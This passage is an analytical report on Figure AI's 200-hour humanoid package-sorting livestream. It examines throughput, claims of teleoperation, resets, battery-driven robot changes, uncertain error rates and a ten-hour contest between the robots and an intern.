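More data is a strong candidate for explaining the speedup. Between 10 and 60 hours of demonstrations, each doubling of the data cut handling time by about 16 percent on average. If that trend had continued, the 4.31-second model would have reached 2.89 seconds with about 280 hours. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, and the trend must flatten eventually because handling a package always takes some time. But 280 hours is not much data for a company of Figure's size. In February 2026, Adcock said that Figure would spend at least $100 million on data that year and that network design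 was no longer the hard problem, according to TBPN Digest (2026), an interview summary. In May he again named training data as one of the company's main bottlenecks, alongside manufacturing capacity, The Star reported.

Sport Mode could also account for a large part of the gain. Going from 4.05 to 2.89 seconds per package means working 1.4 times as fast, which is within the range where Sport Mode helped in early 2025. If the June 2025 model ran without Sport Mode and the livestream policy ran with it, that could in principle explain the whole difference. Figure hasn't said whether either used it.

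The new hardware and the change from a moving belt to a chute may also have helped. Several of these causes probably contributed. More data seems most likely to have been the largest, since Figure had already shown that it worked and then invested heavily in it.

### The dispute over remote control

Some viewers suspected that people were operating the robots remotely, and so doubted that the control system deserved credit for their performance. Figure's use of teleoperation for training doesn't settle the question, because a control system can learn from remote operators and then work without them.

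People had asked before whether humanoid robots were under remote control. In December 2025, one of Tesla's Optimus humanoids was handing out water bottles at an event in Miami when it raised both hands towards its head and fell backwards. Fortune (2025) reported that the movement led some people online to speculate that the robot was copying an operator taking off a virtual-reality headset. In March 2026, Elon Musk asked whether a Figure robot in a video was under remote control, and Adcock answered "Fully autonomous", according to Webull.

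Besides the raised hand, livestream viewers pointed to the way the robot tilted its head, which some thought looked like an operator turning to find the next package.

Pain's description supports Adcock's denial and his explanation that the hand was only moving out of the way. Pain saw the robot lift its left arm to avoid hitting a metal wall whenever it turned towards the chute. He also saw the head sway as the robot followed the packages, which is unsurprising because the robot has cameras in its head.

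In *Figure AI's 81-hour livestream*, the blogger Thousand Miles AI reports Adcock's explanation slightly differently, saying that the head movement itself clears a path for the arm. The blogger may have garbled Adcock's remark about the hand, since he or she also wrongly says that the stream ended after 81 hours.

The robot has to lift its arm past the wall, which explains the gesture without a headset. Thousand Miles AI argues that the gesture's regularity is evidence against teleoperation, because people vary their movements and a trained policy repeats them. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because a remote operator would also have to lift the robot's arm past the wall every time. Even if a robot did make a movement that looked like adjusting a headset, it could have learned it from an operator's demonstrations.

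The robots' speed is somewhat better evidence that they weren't remotely operated. In early 2025, Sport Mode made the policy faster than its human demonstrators. If the 5.0-second result from that period used Sport Mode at its best setting, Figure's remote operators were taking more than five seconds per package. In that case, operators would have had to work at least 1.7 times as fast in May 2026 to produce the livestream average, and sustain that speed in shifts for eight days. Better robots and controls might have made that possible, but it would still have been difficult.

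Helix-02 runs on two graphics processors in the robot's torso and needs no outside network, according to TBPN Digest. Sacra, which researches private companies, says one chip handles planning and the other handles real-time control. Onboard computing doesn't rule out the possibility that someone could send the robots commands. The robots did communicate with one another in some way, because a robot with a low battery signalled for a replacement.

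The evidence makes continuous remote control unlikely, but occasional help is much harder to rule out. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention* notes that warehouse operators need to know about hidden interventions and off-camera resets, and that Adcock's brief remarks to Bloomberg gave no details about recovery. Thousand Miles AI called for an outside audit of time-stamped intervention logs, with a public definition of what counts as an intervention.

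Occasional human help would matter more for the claim of autonomy than for the speed comparison. If an operator had taken over for one minute of every hour, the claim of no intervention would be false, but the robots would still have worked on their own more than 98 percent of the time.

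## Slow stretches, resets and robot changes

The robots' average of 2.89 seconds per package includes all their stops, so they must have worked faster than that between stops. The stops had several causes, and some are better evidence of the robots' abilities than others. Figure planned for robots to walk off and charge, but a robot that closes its hand an inch short of the same box five times in a row has a problem with perception.

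### How to tell the delays apart

A viewer can usually identify the cause of a delay from the robot's hands and the position of the packages.

| Cause | What a viewer sees | What ends the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Failed grasps | The hand closes just short of a package, and the robot tries again | A successful grasp or a reset |
| Hesitation | The robot moves back and forth between packages without picking one up | A package shifts, or the robot resets |
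| Stacked or badly lying boxes | The robot stops in front of boxes that overlap or lie at odd angles | The robot frees a box or resets |
| Empty or jammed chute | No package is within reach; in a jam, packages are stuck higher up | More packages slide down |
| Reset | The arms rise to chest height and the feet shift | The robot starts work again |
| Robot change | The robot walks away and another takes its place | The new robot starts work |

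Pain describes the first two best. The robot he watched often reached about an inch short of a package, which he attributed to poor depth perception. When the packages were in an arrangement that seemed unusual for it, the robot moved back and forth between them without choosing one.

In 2025 Figure gave the policy a memory of the recent past, which made it more robust to interruptions, but the robot Pain watched still hesitated. It may have hesitated because two packages were about equally easy to grasp. People demonstrating the task would sometimes have chosen one and sometimes the other, so a policy that imitates them could switch between the two whenever its view changes slightly.

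The Asia Business Daily reports that robots paused when boxes were stacked or misaligned, and sometimes froze until they reset. A box on top of another can hide the edges of the lower one, or slide when the robot moves the lower one. The categories of delay overlap because an awkward pile can also cause failed grasps and hesitation. Recording each delay under whatever went wrong first would avoid counting one incident three times.

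An empty chute is different because nobody can sort packages that haven't arrived. None of the published accounts clearly describes one, though Pain's suggests that packages sometimes stopped sliding down. A fair comparison would give the robot and the person the same supply of packages or leave out the time each spends waiting.

Slow work is also hard to distinguish from a stop. A robot that misses a package and picks it up on the second try loses a second or two but is still handling packages, so that time belongs in its working pace. A simple rule would be to count any gap of more than ten seconds between placements as a stop. Using the same threshold for robots and people matters more than its exact length.

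### What happens in a reset

According to Pain, the robot reset after five or six failed grasps in a row. It raised its arms to chest height, repositioned its feet, paused and then went back to work. Pain guessed from the way it paused that it was restarting its software.

Adcock described the trigger more broadly in a statement that Glitchwire quotes, saying that Helix resets automatically if "the robot gets stuck or the AI policy goes out of distribution". Out of distribution means that the robot's situation is unlike those in its training data. A policy that learned from demonstrations has few relevant examples for such a situation, and its next movement may lead to an even less familiar one.

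Returning to a starting posture probably helps because many demonstrations would have begun from a similar one. The robot also gets a clear view of the packages with its arms out of the way, and moving its feet changes its viewing angle slightly. But the reset doesn't rearrange the pile, so if a badly positioned box caused the problem, it could happen again.

Figure doesn't seem to have explained how Helix detects that a robot is stuck. It could count failed grasps, measure the time since the last placement or use a separate network that detects unfamiliar situations. With a timer, the robot would lose the same amount of time before every reset, while a system that detected problems early could avoid much of that delay.

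Automatic recovery is valuable even when it is slow, because a 20-second stop could easily last several minutes if a person had to walk over and restart the robot. Fox News points out that a robot that needs help every few minutes quickly becomes a burden.

### What the stops cost

Figure hasn't published the length or frequency of the resets, so the examples here use assumed numbers. At the robots' average pace, a 20-second stop costs about seven packages:

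20 / 2.89 = 6.9 packages

Failed grasps before a reset also take time. If a robot makes six failed attempts of two seconds each and then takes 20 seconds to reset, it loses 32 seconds, in which it could have sorted about 11 packages.

The total time lost over the run depends on the working pace, which Figure doesn't seem to have published either. Suppose it was 2.6 seconds per package:

handling time = 249,560 × 2.6 seconds = 180.2 hours

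time lost to stops = 200 − 180.2 = 19.8 hours

In that case the station would have stood idle for about 10 percent of the run, or six minutes in every hour. Small changes in the assumed working pace make a large difference:

| Assumed working pace (seconds per package) | Hours lost to stops | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 26.7 | 13.3% |
| 2.6 | 19.8 | 9.9% |
| 2.7 | 12.8 | 6.4% |
| 2.8 | 5.9 | 2.9% |

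If every stop lasted 20 seconds, a working pace of 2.6 seconds per package would imply about 18 stops an hour, or one every three and a half minutes. A pace of 2.8 seconds would imply about five an hour. Adcock told viewers they would "occasionally" see a reset, which fits five an hour much better than 18. So either the robots' working pace was slower than 2.6 seconds, or much of the lost time came from hesitations and waits that didn't end in a reset.

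Someone with a recording of the stream could settle this fairly quickly by timing several uninterrupted runs of 50 packages, at different hours and with different robots. Those times would give a working pace, which could be used in the calculation above to find the time lost.

The 2.89-second average already includes any stops, but the time they took affects how Figure could improve it. If stops took up 10 percent of the run, eliminating them would raise throughput from 1,248 to about 1,385 packages an hour without the robots moving any faster. If they took up only 3 percent, nearly all gains would have to come from faster handling.

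### A possible helper at the chute

Pain also thought someone off camera was using "what looks like a broom handle" to nudge packages down the chute when the robot got stuck.

Pain presented this as an impression, and it seems that no other viewer has confirmed it and Figure hasn't responded to it. He admired the robots and mentioned the pole only in passing, so he had no obvious reason to make it up. But he may have misread what he saw. Packages can shift when others land behind them, and part of the chute or a mechanical pusher could look like a pole at the edge of the picture.

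"There's absolutely no teleoperation into this," Adcock said, according to The Machine Herald. A person moving packages with a pole would not be controlling the robot, so his denial and Pain's impression could both be true.

Help of this kind would still matter to a claim of no human intervention, though how much depends on why the person stepped in. In a warehouse, people or machines upstream normally keep a chute supplied, and clearing a jam beyond the robot's reach would be part of that work. But a person who rearranges packages because the robot can't decide which one to take is doing part of the robot's job. Pain said the help came when the robot was stuck, which sounds more like the second case. He also said the robot's hesitation could end only if a package moved or the robot was reset.

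Nudges could also have affected the measured speed. The robots were about 0.11 seconds per package faster than Adcock's three-second figure for people, or roughly 143 seconds over an hour. If each nudge saved a 20-second stop, about seven an hour would account for the whole margin. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened, but a few minutes of a helper's time each day would be enough to bring the pace from just over three seconds per package to just under.

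A reasonable check would be to look for packages that move when neither the robot nor another package has touched them. A second camera pointed at the top of the chute would have shown the answer during the livestream.

### Robot changes and battery life

Robot changes are the easiest stops to recognise. The Asia Business Daily describes one in which a robot named Gary slowly stepped away, another named Frank moved in to continue, and Gary walked to the charging station. According to Figure AI's *Introducing Figure 03*, coils in the feet let a robot charge wirelessly at 2 kilowatts by stepping onto a stand.

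heise online gives a battery life of about four hours, while Figure AI's *F.03 Battery Development* gives five hours "at peak performance" from a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery. Draining that battery would take an average power draw of 575 watts over four hours or 460 watts over five.

Viewers reported very different stint lengths. About four hours into the stream, Alan Timm wrote in the thread with Messerschmidt that each robot worked for one hour before another replaced it. He suggested this was because the battery lasted only an hour at this level of activity and the robot needed to cool down.

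The first explanation is very unlikely, because a robot would have to draw 2.3 kilowatts to empty its battery in an hour, five times the average implied by Figure's number. An hour of sorting should use only about a fifth to a quarter of the charge. The robots may have needed to cool down, since motors heat up under constant use, but Figure doesn't seem to have confirmed this. Figure may also have changed robots early so that a well-charged replacement was always ready.

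At the other extreme, The Asia Business Daily says that Gary stopped after about 7 hours and 44 minutes and about 10,000 packages. Those are almost certainly totals for the whole stream. The station as a whole passed 10,000 packages at about that time, and Timm had already seen robots take turns by the fourth hour. A viewer quoted in Glitchwire wrote, "Frank the tank, 10k packages!" Frank had just taken over from Gary when the counter reached 10,000, so the viewer was probably also crediting one robot with everyone's work.

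heise online, writing after the run had ended, says that a robot left when its battery was nearly empty. Timm could have seen only about four stints when he wrote, so Figure may have used one-hour stints at first and longer ones later.

Whether the robots worked one-hour or four-hour stints has little effect on their speed. One-hour stints would mean about 200 robot changes over the run, and four-hour stints about 50. If each change stopped work for a minute, the robots would have lost 3.3 hours with one-hour stints and 50 minutes with four-hour stints, or at most 1.7 percent of the run. Robot changes alone could account for 20 lost hours only if each lasted six minutes with one-hour stints, or 24 minutes with four-hour stints, and viewers would surely have noticed pauses that long.

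Some robot changes may have been unrelated to charging. Adcock said that a robot with a software or hardware problem can walk to maintenance by itself while another takes over. Timm found no explanation for why Rose replaced Frank on 14 May. Frank may have had a fault, or Figure may have wanted to inspect it or try another robot.

### Output per robot

The station's throughput of 1,248 packages an hour required several robots, of which only one worked at a time. With three robots sharing the station, the output per robot owned is:

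1,248 / 3 = 416 packages per hour

Viewers had seen five robot names by 18 May, according to The Rundown Robotics. If Figure needed all five robots to keep the station running, each averaged about 250 packages an hour. But Figure didn't disclose the size of its fleet, according to The Machine Herald, and the station may have needed fewer than five.

The charging figures suggest that even three were more than the batteries required. Charging an empty battery at 2 kilowatts takes at least:

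2.3 / 2 = 1.15 hours, or 69 minutes

Charging probably takes longer in practice, because wireless charging loses some energy and batteries usually charge more slowly as they fill up. But a robot that works for four hours gives its partner four hours to recharge, so two robots should be able to keep one station running. That would raise the output to 624 packages an hour per robot. The third robot on the livestream was probably there as a spare or to give the others time to cool.

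A large warehouse could share spare robots among stations. If every robot worked for four hours and then charged for 1.15 hours, ten stations would need about 13 robots, and each robot would average about 960 packages an hour. This estimate ignores maintenance and assumes the robots charge at different times.

*Introducing Figure 03* also says that the robot can run almost continuously if it can step onto a charging mat for part of the time. The robot barely moves its feet at a sorting station, so a company might be able to put the mat under it while it works. The charger delivers more than three times the power the robot seems to use, so robots might not need to swap places to charge. On the livestream, though, the robots left the station to charge.

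Output per robot matters for cost, but comparing each robot's 416 packages an hour with one person's hourly speed would be misleading, because a station that runs day and night also needs at least three people on eight-hour shifts. At that rate, each robot would account for about 10,000 packages a day. One person who took three seconds per package for eight hours without a break would sort 9,600. By this measure, owning three robots per station is roughly like employing one person for each of three shifts.

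### What Figure counted as a failure

At 24 hours, Adcock said that the robots had worked "without a failure". He wasn't counting robot changes, resets or dropped packages.

The Rundown Robotics reported that Figure would continue until "robot failure". Figure doesn't seem to have published a definition of that term, but OODA Loop took it to mean a physical breakdown. Under that definition, resets would not count as failures, however often they happened.

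A hardware fault might not have stopped the run if the faulty robot could walk to maintenance while another took over. It isn't clear whether Adcock would have counted that as a failure. If Frank left on 14 May because of a fault, the station's record would still be intact, but heise online's description of "200 hours without a hardware problem" would be wrong.

TechRepublic reported the company's claim of "no downtime" at 30 hours. Viewers saw the robots stop, so the claim makes sense only if "downtime" means that no robot was available to work.

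"We haven't had a failure yet, but statistically we probably will at some point," Adcock said, according to Glitchwire. If breakdowns happen at random and at a constant rate, a system that breaks down once every 200 working hours on average has a 37 percent chance of getting through 200 hours without one. A system that breaks down every 67 hours on average still has a 5 percent chance. The run is therefore good evidence that breakdowns don't happen daily, but they could still happen every couple of weeks.

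The run is even weaker evidence about long-term wear. If five robots had shared the work equally, each would have sorted packages for only 40 hours, about one working week for a person.

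## Wrongly placed and dropped packages

The average of 2.89 seconds per package means little without an error rate. A robot could be very fast if it pushed every package straight onto the belt without looking for the label, but it would be nearly useless because the scanner would miss many of the barcodes.

### What each kind of error costs

A package with its label on the side or top stays on the belt, but the scanner can't read the label. The warehouse can send the package back for another try or divert it to someone with a handheld scanner. If the robots placed 10 percent of packages this way, about 125 packages an hour would go unread. If each took 10 seconds to handle, a person would spend about 21 minutes of every hour on them. At 5 percent, it would be about 10 minutes.

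The effect of a wrongly placed package also depends on the scanners. Automation World's *Image-Based Readers Boost Shipping Efficiency* describes a shipping line with one barcode reader aimed at the front of each carton and another at the label on its side. A side reader could scan some of the sideways labels that a reader under the belt would miss. Those two readers read 99.5 and 99.8 percent of barcodes, so each missed at most one in 200. A robot that placed one package in ten wrongly would cause at least 20 times as many missed scans as either reader.

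Each dropped package takes more work to deal with than a label error. Someone has to notice it on the floor, fetch it and check it for damage. If nobody notices, the customer's parcel is late or lost. If one package in a hundred fell off the belt and each took a minute to deal with, that would add 12 minutes of work an hour. This is more than half the work from the label errors above, with a tenth as many packages.

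A robot can also push a package through unturned when the label isn't underneath. The scanner misses the barcode, just as it would if the robot had turned the package the wrong way, but the robot has saved itself the time of turning it. Skipped turns therefore make the average pace look better. Say a robot takes 3.04 seconds over each package it handles properly, but pushes one in ten through unturned in 1.5 seconds:

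average pace = 0.9 × 3.04 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 2.89 seconds per package

Viewers who reported labels facing the wrong way generally didn't say whether the robot had turned the package badly or hadn't turned it at all, so it is unclear how often this happened on the livestream.

### What viewers saw

Ohio State roboticist Ayanna Howard was probably the best qualified of the people who commented on accuracy. According to Humanoid Guide, she told Business Insider that the run was impressive but that the robots still looked like a "science project". She pointed to packages on the belt with the barcode facing the wrong way and to one that the robot knocked off the conveyor. She doesn't seem to have estimated an error rate.

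AI Brief's *Figure AI turns a package-sorting robot into a 24-hour livestream test* (2026) dates the Business Insider article to 15 May, so Howard's remarks cover at most the first two days. The Machine Herald found the same "science project" remark in Crypto Briefing and the Seoul Economic Daily. These reports probably all describe one person's observations, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

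The hobbyists who saw robots place boxes worse than soft bags were watching on the first two days. About four hours into the stream, Alan Timm also told the mailing list he shared with Messerschmidt that he had just seen a soft package fall off the side of the conveyor. So the near-perfect record with soft packages that Timm described was for turning them, not for keeping them on the belt.

On the second day, the hobbyists in the thread that Messerschmidt (2026) started with *Fwd* disagreed about the robot's accuracy. Karim Virani wrote that the robot seemed very accurate and that he had seen one error, with a bag, in five minutes. He also explained that it was placing labels face down on purpose, apparently because he thought Messerschmidt had mistaken correct placements for errors. Messerschmidt replied that several boxes had not been face down while he watched.

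Virani's observation is the closest thing to a measured error rate. He saw one error in five minutes, which at the average pace is about 104 packages, so the rate was about 1 percent. With so few packages, the true rate could easily be anywhere from almost zero to 5 percent. If the robots had been misplacing 10 percent of packages, he should have seen about ten errors, so either they were doing better than that during those five minutes or he missed most of the mistakes.

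He could have missed some wrongly placed packages, because a camera can show at most three faces of a box at once. A label that is out of sight may be on the bottom, where it belongs, or on one of the two hidden sides. Casual viewers are likely to count both cases as correct. This is less of a problem with flat bags.

Pain gave the highest estimate for dropped packages. He wrote on 20 May, near the end of the run, that the robot flung "one in every hundred packages" off the side of the belt. He added that it sometimes turned packages the wrong way, but didn't estimate how often. His rate for dropped packages, which sounds more like an impression than a count, would mean about 12 an hour and 2,500 over the whole run.

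If Pain was right and the same packages were going round in a loop, someone must have been picking up dropped ones or adding new ones. Otherwise, a loop of 500 packages would have been empty after about 40 hours. Published accounts don't seem to mention staff doing this, though it could easily have happened off camera.

Other reports suggest fewer errors. David Nield, who watched part of the first eight hours for TechRadar, saw the robots sort everything correctly "bar a couple of exceptions". He didn't say how long he watched, so his error rate is unclear. Two errors would be about 2 percent of the packages handled in five minutes but 0.3 percent of those handled in half an hour.

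The Machine Herald also cites a 0.3 percent "breakage rate" from BigGo Finance that it could not confirm elsewhere. That would be about 750 packages over the run. The rate doesn't cover labels. If breakage means damage, it could be compatible with Pain's figure, because a soft bag can fall off a belt without breaking.

Pain mentions that it was "a bit of an event for chat" when something went wrong. At a 10 percent error rate, there would have been a mistake every 29 seconds, too often to be much of an event. But viewers were probably more excited by a package flying off the belt than by a box with its label on the side. A label-down rate above 90 percent seems most consistent with these reports, though it could be lower if nobody noticed some of the sideways boxes.

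### The 90 percent target

Adcock seems to have given only one accuracy figure during the run, a target he mentioned to Bloomberg. The report in The Star paraphrases it as "a goal of reaching 90% success rates when packages flip for barcode scanning", which has at least two possible meanings.

If Figure wanted the robots to place 90 percent of all packages label-down, which is the obvious interpretation, its goal was strangely low. Its older robot had already managed between 92 and 94.4 percent in the company's own tests in 2025.

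The other possibility is that the 90 percent applied only to packages the robot had to flip. If half the packages were already label-down and the robot left them that way, a 90 percent success rate on the rest would give a higher overall rate:

label-down rate = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 95 percent

This reading would put the target slightly above the 2025 results, so it explains the number better. But the first reading could still be right. The livestream robots were faster than the 2025 model, and Figure had already found that moving too fast made its robots imprecise, so it may have accepted lower accuracy in exchange for speed. The mix of packages may also have been harder to sort, or Bloomberg's reporter may have shortened a longer answer.

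Under either reading, 90 percent is a goal, so using it as the livestream's error rate would be a guess. Figure doesn't seem to have published a measured rate since. AI Productivity's *Figure AI Ran Its Robots Nonstop for 8 Days* notes that the company had released no detailed error rates for the run. In 2025, Figure reported the percentage of packages "correctly oriented for scanning" alongside its handling times, so it already has a suitable measure.

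### Seconds per correctly placed package

Dividing the average pace by the label-down rate gives the time per correctly placed package. At the 90 percent target, the result is:

2.89 / 0.90 = 3.21 seconds per correctly placed package

At a label-down rate of 95 percent, the robots would place one package correctly every 3.04 seconds. They would need a rate of about 96 percent to place one correctly every three seconds.

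The division works because a wrongly placed package takes time but doesn't count as sorted. If those packages came round again and the robot placed 90 percent of them correctly each time, it would need an average of 1.11 attempts per package. This somewhat understates the attempts needed, since a package the robot has already misplaced is probably one of the harder ones. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend on unread and fallen packages.

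If the on-screen counter recorded only successful scans, the 2.89 seconds needs no such adjustment.

People also make mistakes, so adjusting only the robots' pace would be unfair. A tired worker can miss a label or push a box through unturned, and Adcock's three seconds for people came without an error rate. This table applies the same adjustment to both:

| Label-down rate | Robots, at 2.89 seconds per package | Person, at 3.00 seconds per package |
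|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.21 | 3.33 |
| 95% | 3.04 | 3.16 |
| 98% | 2.95 | 3.06 |
| 99% | 2.92 | 3.03 |

If both are equally accurate, the robots keep their lead of about 4 percent. If the robots get 95 percent right and the person gets 98 percent, they are about equally fast. If the robots get 90 percent right and the person gets 99 percent, the person is about 6 percent faster. Small differences in accuracy can therefore decide which is faster, and neither accuracy rate is known.

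### How to measure the error rate from the video

Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of errors from the livestream. Making one wouldn't be very hard, since 1,000 packages take up only about 48 minutes of video.

Those minutes should come from all over the run. Someone could pick 40 random starting times across the 200 hours and watch 75 seconds from each, which would give about 1,040 packages. The times should be random because clips people share online tend to show either spectacular mistakes or unusually smooth work. A window with a reset or a robot change should stay in the sample, even though it has fewer packages to count.

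The rules for what counts as an error should be in writing before anyone starts. Virani and Messerschmidt's exchange shows how easily two people can misunderstand each other about even a simple task. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, ran into a related problem when it used AI to review video clips. A general pass-or-reject judgement could easily miss a clip whose last few frames had turned green, and focused checks that required specific visible evidence worked better. For the package station, the rules could be:

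| Result | What the counter must see |
|---|---|
| Correct | The label goes underneath, and the package stays on the belt |
| Wrong face | The label is on the top or a side when the package leaves the picture |
| Pushed through | Same as wrong face, but the robot never turned the package |
| Off the belt | The package falls or flies off before it leaves the picture |
| Unclear | The video doesn't show where the label ended up |

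Each package should be counted in only one row. The person counting needs to follow the label while the robot turns the package, because the final position may hide it. Some packages will still be unclear, so the error rate should be calculated twice. With 50 errors and 30 unclear packages in 1,000, the rate is 5 percent if all the unclear ones were correct and 8 percent if all were wrong.

Two people should count the same windows without seeing each other's results, then rewatch the packages they disagree about. Comparing their lists also gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Say one person finds 45 errors, the other finds 42, and 38 are on both lists. The first person caught 38 of the second's 42, or about 90 percent, so the 45 errors that he or she found are probably about 90 percent of the total:

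45 × 42 / 38 = about 50 errors

Together, the two people found 49 errors, so they probably missed about one. This estimate doesn't include errors that neither person could have seen because the camera angle hid the label.

Even a perfect count of 1,000 packages leaves some uncertainty, because a different random sample would contain a slightly different number of errors. For an error rate of 5 percent, the usual 95 percent margin is:

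1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) = 0.0135, or about 1.4 percentage points

The true error rate would then probably be between 3.6 and 6.4 percent, and the time per correctly placed package between 3.00 and 3.09 seconds. That is barely precise enough to distinguish the robots' pace from three seconds per package. Counting 4,000 packages would halve the margins of error and require a little over three hours of video.

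The real margin would be somewhat wider, because errors probably come in clusters. A run of awkward boxes can cause several mistakes in a minute, while the next ten minutes of easy bags may cause few or none. Many short windows are therefore better than a few long ones with the same total number of packages.

Error rates should also be reported separately for bags and boxes. If the robots placed 98 percent of bags correctly but only 85 percent of boxes, their overall label-down rate would be 95.4 percent with four bags for every box and 91.5 percent with equal numbers. A warehouse that handles mostly boxes could then have far more unread packages than the livestream did, even with the same robots and software.

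## The ten-hour contest between a robot and an intern

Adcock gave no source for his claim that people take about three seconds per package, but Figure did measure one person's speed. On 17 May 2026, the fifth day of the livestream, an intern named Aimé Gérard sorted packages against the robots for ten hours. He won by 12,924 packages to 12,732.

Adcock announced the contest by writing, "We got bored. Time for Man vs. Machine," according to ForkLog's *Figure AI’s Robots Defeated by Human in Parcel Sorting Contest*. Imperatrice (2026), in *« C’est la dernière fois qu’un humain gagnera »*, dates it to 17 May, while Live in the Future dates it to 18 May. The ten-hour contest must have started on 17 May, because Imperatrice's article, published at 2:19 a.m. California time on 18 May, already included the result.

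### The rules and the breaks

Gérard did the same label-down task as the robots, according to BeInCrypto's *Human Intern Beats Figure AI’s Humanoid Robot in 10-Hour Contest*. Whoever placed more packages in ten hours won. Figure doesn't seem to have published more detailed rules, such as whether a package counted if its label was on the side.

The robots took turns, although many headlines described one man against one robot. ForkLog reports that a second robot took over after about an hour and that the next change came more than three hours later, but Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test* says the robots rotated about every hour. ForkLog's version is more specific, so it is probably closer to what happened.

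Nobody took over for Gérard when he rested. BeInCrypto reports that he received meal breaks and paid rest breaks under California labor law, but Figure doesn't seem to have said how long they lasted.

California law gives a reasonable estimate of Gérard's time off. Employers must offer most people who work more than five hours a 30-minute meal break that starts by the end of the fifth hour. A second meal break is required only if the person works more than ten hours. Employers must also offer ten minutes of paid rest for every four hours of work, or major part of four hours, which comes to 20 minutes in a ten-hour shift. So Gérard was entitled to at least 50 minutes off.

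He may have taken more or less than 50 minutes. Figure could have given him a longer lunch, or he could have cut a break short to protect his lead, because California employers have to offer breaks but don't have to make sure workers take them. The state's labor regulator doesn't count toilet trips as rest breaks, so his bathroom break may have been on top of the 50 minutes.

### Gérard's working pace

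Adcock's post with the final scores gave averages of 2.79 seconds per package for Gérard and 2.83 for the robots. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so:

Gérard: 36,000 / 12,924 = 2.79 seconds per package

robots: 36,000 / 12,732 = 2.83 seconds per package

Both results match Adcock's numbers, so he divided the full ten hours by each count, and Gérard's average of 2.79 seconds per package includes his breaks. The clock doesn't seem to have stopped for them, since ForkLog reports that the robots kept working during his breaks and lunch.

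If he took exactly 50 minutes off, he had 33,000 seconds left for sorting:

working pace = 33,000 / 12,924 = 2.55 seconds per package

That is about 10 percent less time per package than the robots' average. The gap depends on how long he was away:

| Total breaks | Gérard's working pace (seconds per package) | Time saved compared with the robots' average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.79 | 1.5% |
| 30 minutes | 2.65 | 6.4% |
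| 50 minutes | 2.55 | 9.7% |
| 60 minutes | 2.51 | 11.3% |
| 75 minutes | 2.44 | 13.8% |

Gérard's advantage in working pace was smaller than these percentages, because the robots' 2.83 seconds per package includes time lost to resets and changes. If the robots lost 5 percent of the contest to stops, they took 2.69 seconds per package while working, and Gérard was only about 5 percent faster. He was probably still faster while working, because the robots could have matched his pace, excluding 50 minutes of breaks, only if they had lost nearly 10 percent of the ten hours to stops.

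### How the lead changed

The winning margin of 192 packages was worth about nine minutes of work:

192 × 2.83 = 543 seconds

Gérard won by so few packages that one more ten-minute break would have reversed the result. At his working pace of 2.55 seconds per package, he would have sorted 235 fewer packages.

The robots overtook the intern around the fifth hour, after he took a bathroom break, BeInCrypto reports. He later regained the lead, according to ProPakistani. Neither outlet gives the score at those points.

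A bathroom break seems too short to explain the change by itself. The robots would place only about 64 packages in three minutes. If Gérard worked at 2.55 seconds per package, he gained about 137 packages on the robots in every hour without a break, so he should have been well ahead by the fifth hour. Lunch is a better explanation. The law required Figure to offer it at about that time, and the robots would place 636 packages in half an hour.

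The table below shows how the contest would have gone at constant speeds, with a 30-minute lunch after 5 hours and 10-minute rests after 2.5 and 7.5 hours. Those break times are guesses.

| Time into the contest | What has just happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 h 30 min | Gérard has worked without a break | Gérard ahead by 342 |
| 2 h 40 min | First rest | Gérard ahead by 130 |
| 5 h | Back at work until lunch | Gérard ahead by 448 |
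| 5 h 30 min | Lunch | Robots ahead by 188 |
| 7 h 30 min | Two more hours of work | Gérard ahead by 85 |
| 7 h 40 min | Second rest | Robots ahead by 127 |
| 10 h | End | Gérard ahead by 192 |

This agrees with the reports that the robots went ahead around the middle of the shift and Gérard later regained the lead. It also suggests that the robots may have passed him again during his second rest and stayed ahead until about 8 hours and 36 minutes into the contest.

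ForkLog says that Gérard tired and slowed down, as people had expected. Many people who bet on the contest on Polymarket, an online prediction market, had been confident that the robots would win.

If the break times above are about right, though, he can't have slowed very much. A lead of more than 636 packages before lunch would have kept him in front through the break, and the robots would never have passed him. Since they did, his working pace before lunch must have been 2.48 seconds per package or slower. To reach his final total, he then had to average 2.63 seconds or better afterwards. He therefore slowed by about 6 percent at most, which is impressive for someone who turned over nearly 13,000 packages in a day.

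### The sore forearm

Gérard finished with blisters on his fingers and a sore left forearm. "He said his left forearm is basically broken," Adcock wrote, with a laughing emoji. Live in the Future reported this as an injury, listing "Broken forearm" as his condition after the shift.

It was almost certainly a figure of speech. ForkLog describes the forearm as sore, and the Asia Business Daily quotes Gérard as saying his arms felt "about to break". He could hardly have kept gripping and turning a package every two or three seconds with a real fracture.

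Only one of the intern's forearms seems to have hurt badly, so he may have used his left hand for most of the gripping or lifting. That would make sense if his station was laid out like the robots', with the packages arriving on the left.

### What one intern on one day can show

The contest shows that at least one person could beat the robots' pace over a full shift, including breaks. It also suggests that Adcock's figure of three seconds per package for people was slightly too slow. At that pace for the whole ten hours, Gérard would have placed 12,000 packages and lost by 732.

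The contest is much weaker evidence about people in general. Live in the Future describes Gérard as a college student, and Figure doesn't seem to have said whether he had practised or how it chose him. Someone new to the job would probably get faster over the first few days, so an experienced sorter might have won more easily. But Figure may have picked the quickest person in the office, or someone who had already spent weeks handling packages around the robots.

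Gérard also had more reason to work hard than most people do on an ordinary shift, with a live audience, a running score and his chief executive watching. If he had been 2 percent slower, he would have placed about 12,666 packages and lost.

The robots' speed varied too. Over the whole 200-hour run they averaged 2.89 seconds per package, or 12,478 packages every ten hours. Gérard's total was 446 higher than that, more than twice his actual winning margin. A difference of 0.04 seconds per package on one day is too small to establish which side is faster.

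It is doubtful that the intern could have kept up this pace. BeInCrypto notes that the contest was a single shift and that his lead might not last a full working week. In five such days he would have to turn about 64,600 packages, and he would start the second day with blisters. Gloves, practice and rotating between jobs would probably help, but most people would surely choose a slower pace if they had to come back every morning.

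The scores don't settle who was more accurate. Humanoid.guide points out that the published result covers throughput only, with no error rates, no record of interventions and no information about how differences between parcels affected either side. The margin was just 1.5 percent, so a small difference in accuracy could have reversed the result or made it decisive:

| Label-down rate, Gérard | Label-down rate, robots | Correct packages, Gérard | Correct packages, robots | Winner |
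|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 12,278 | 12,095 | Gérard, by 183 |
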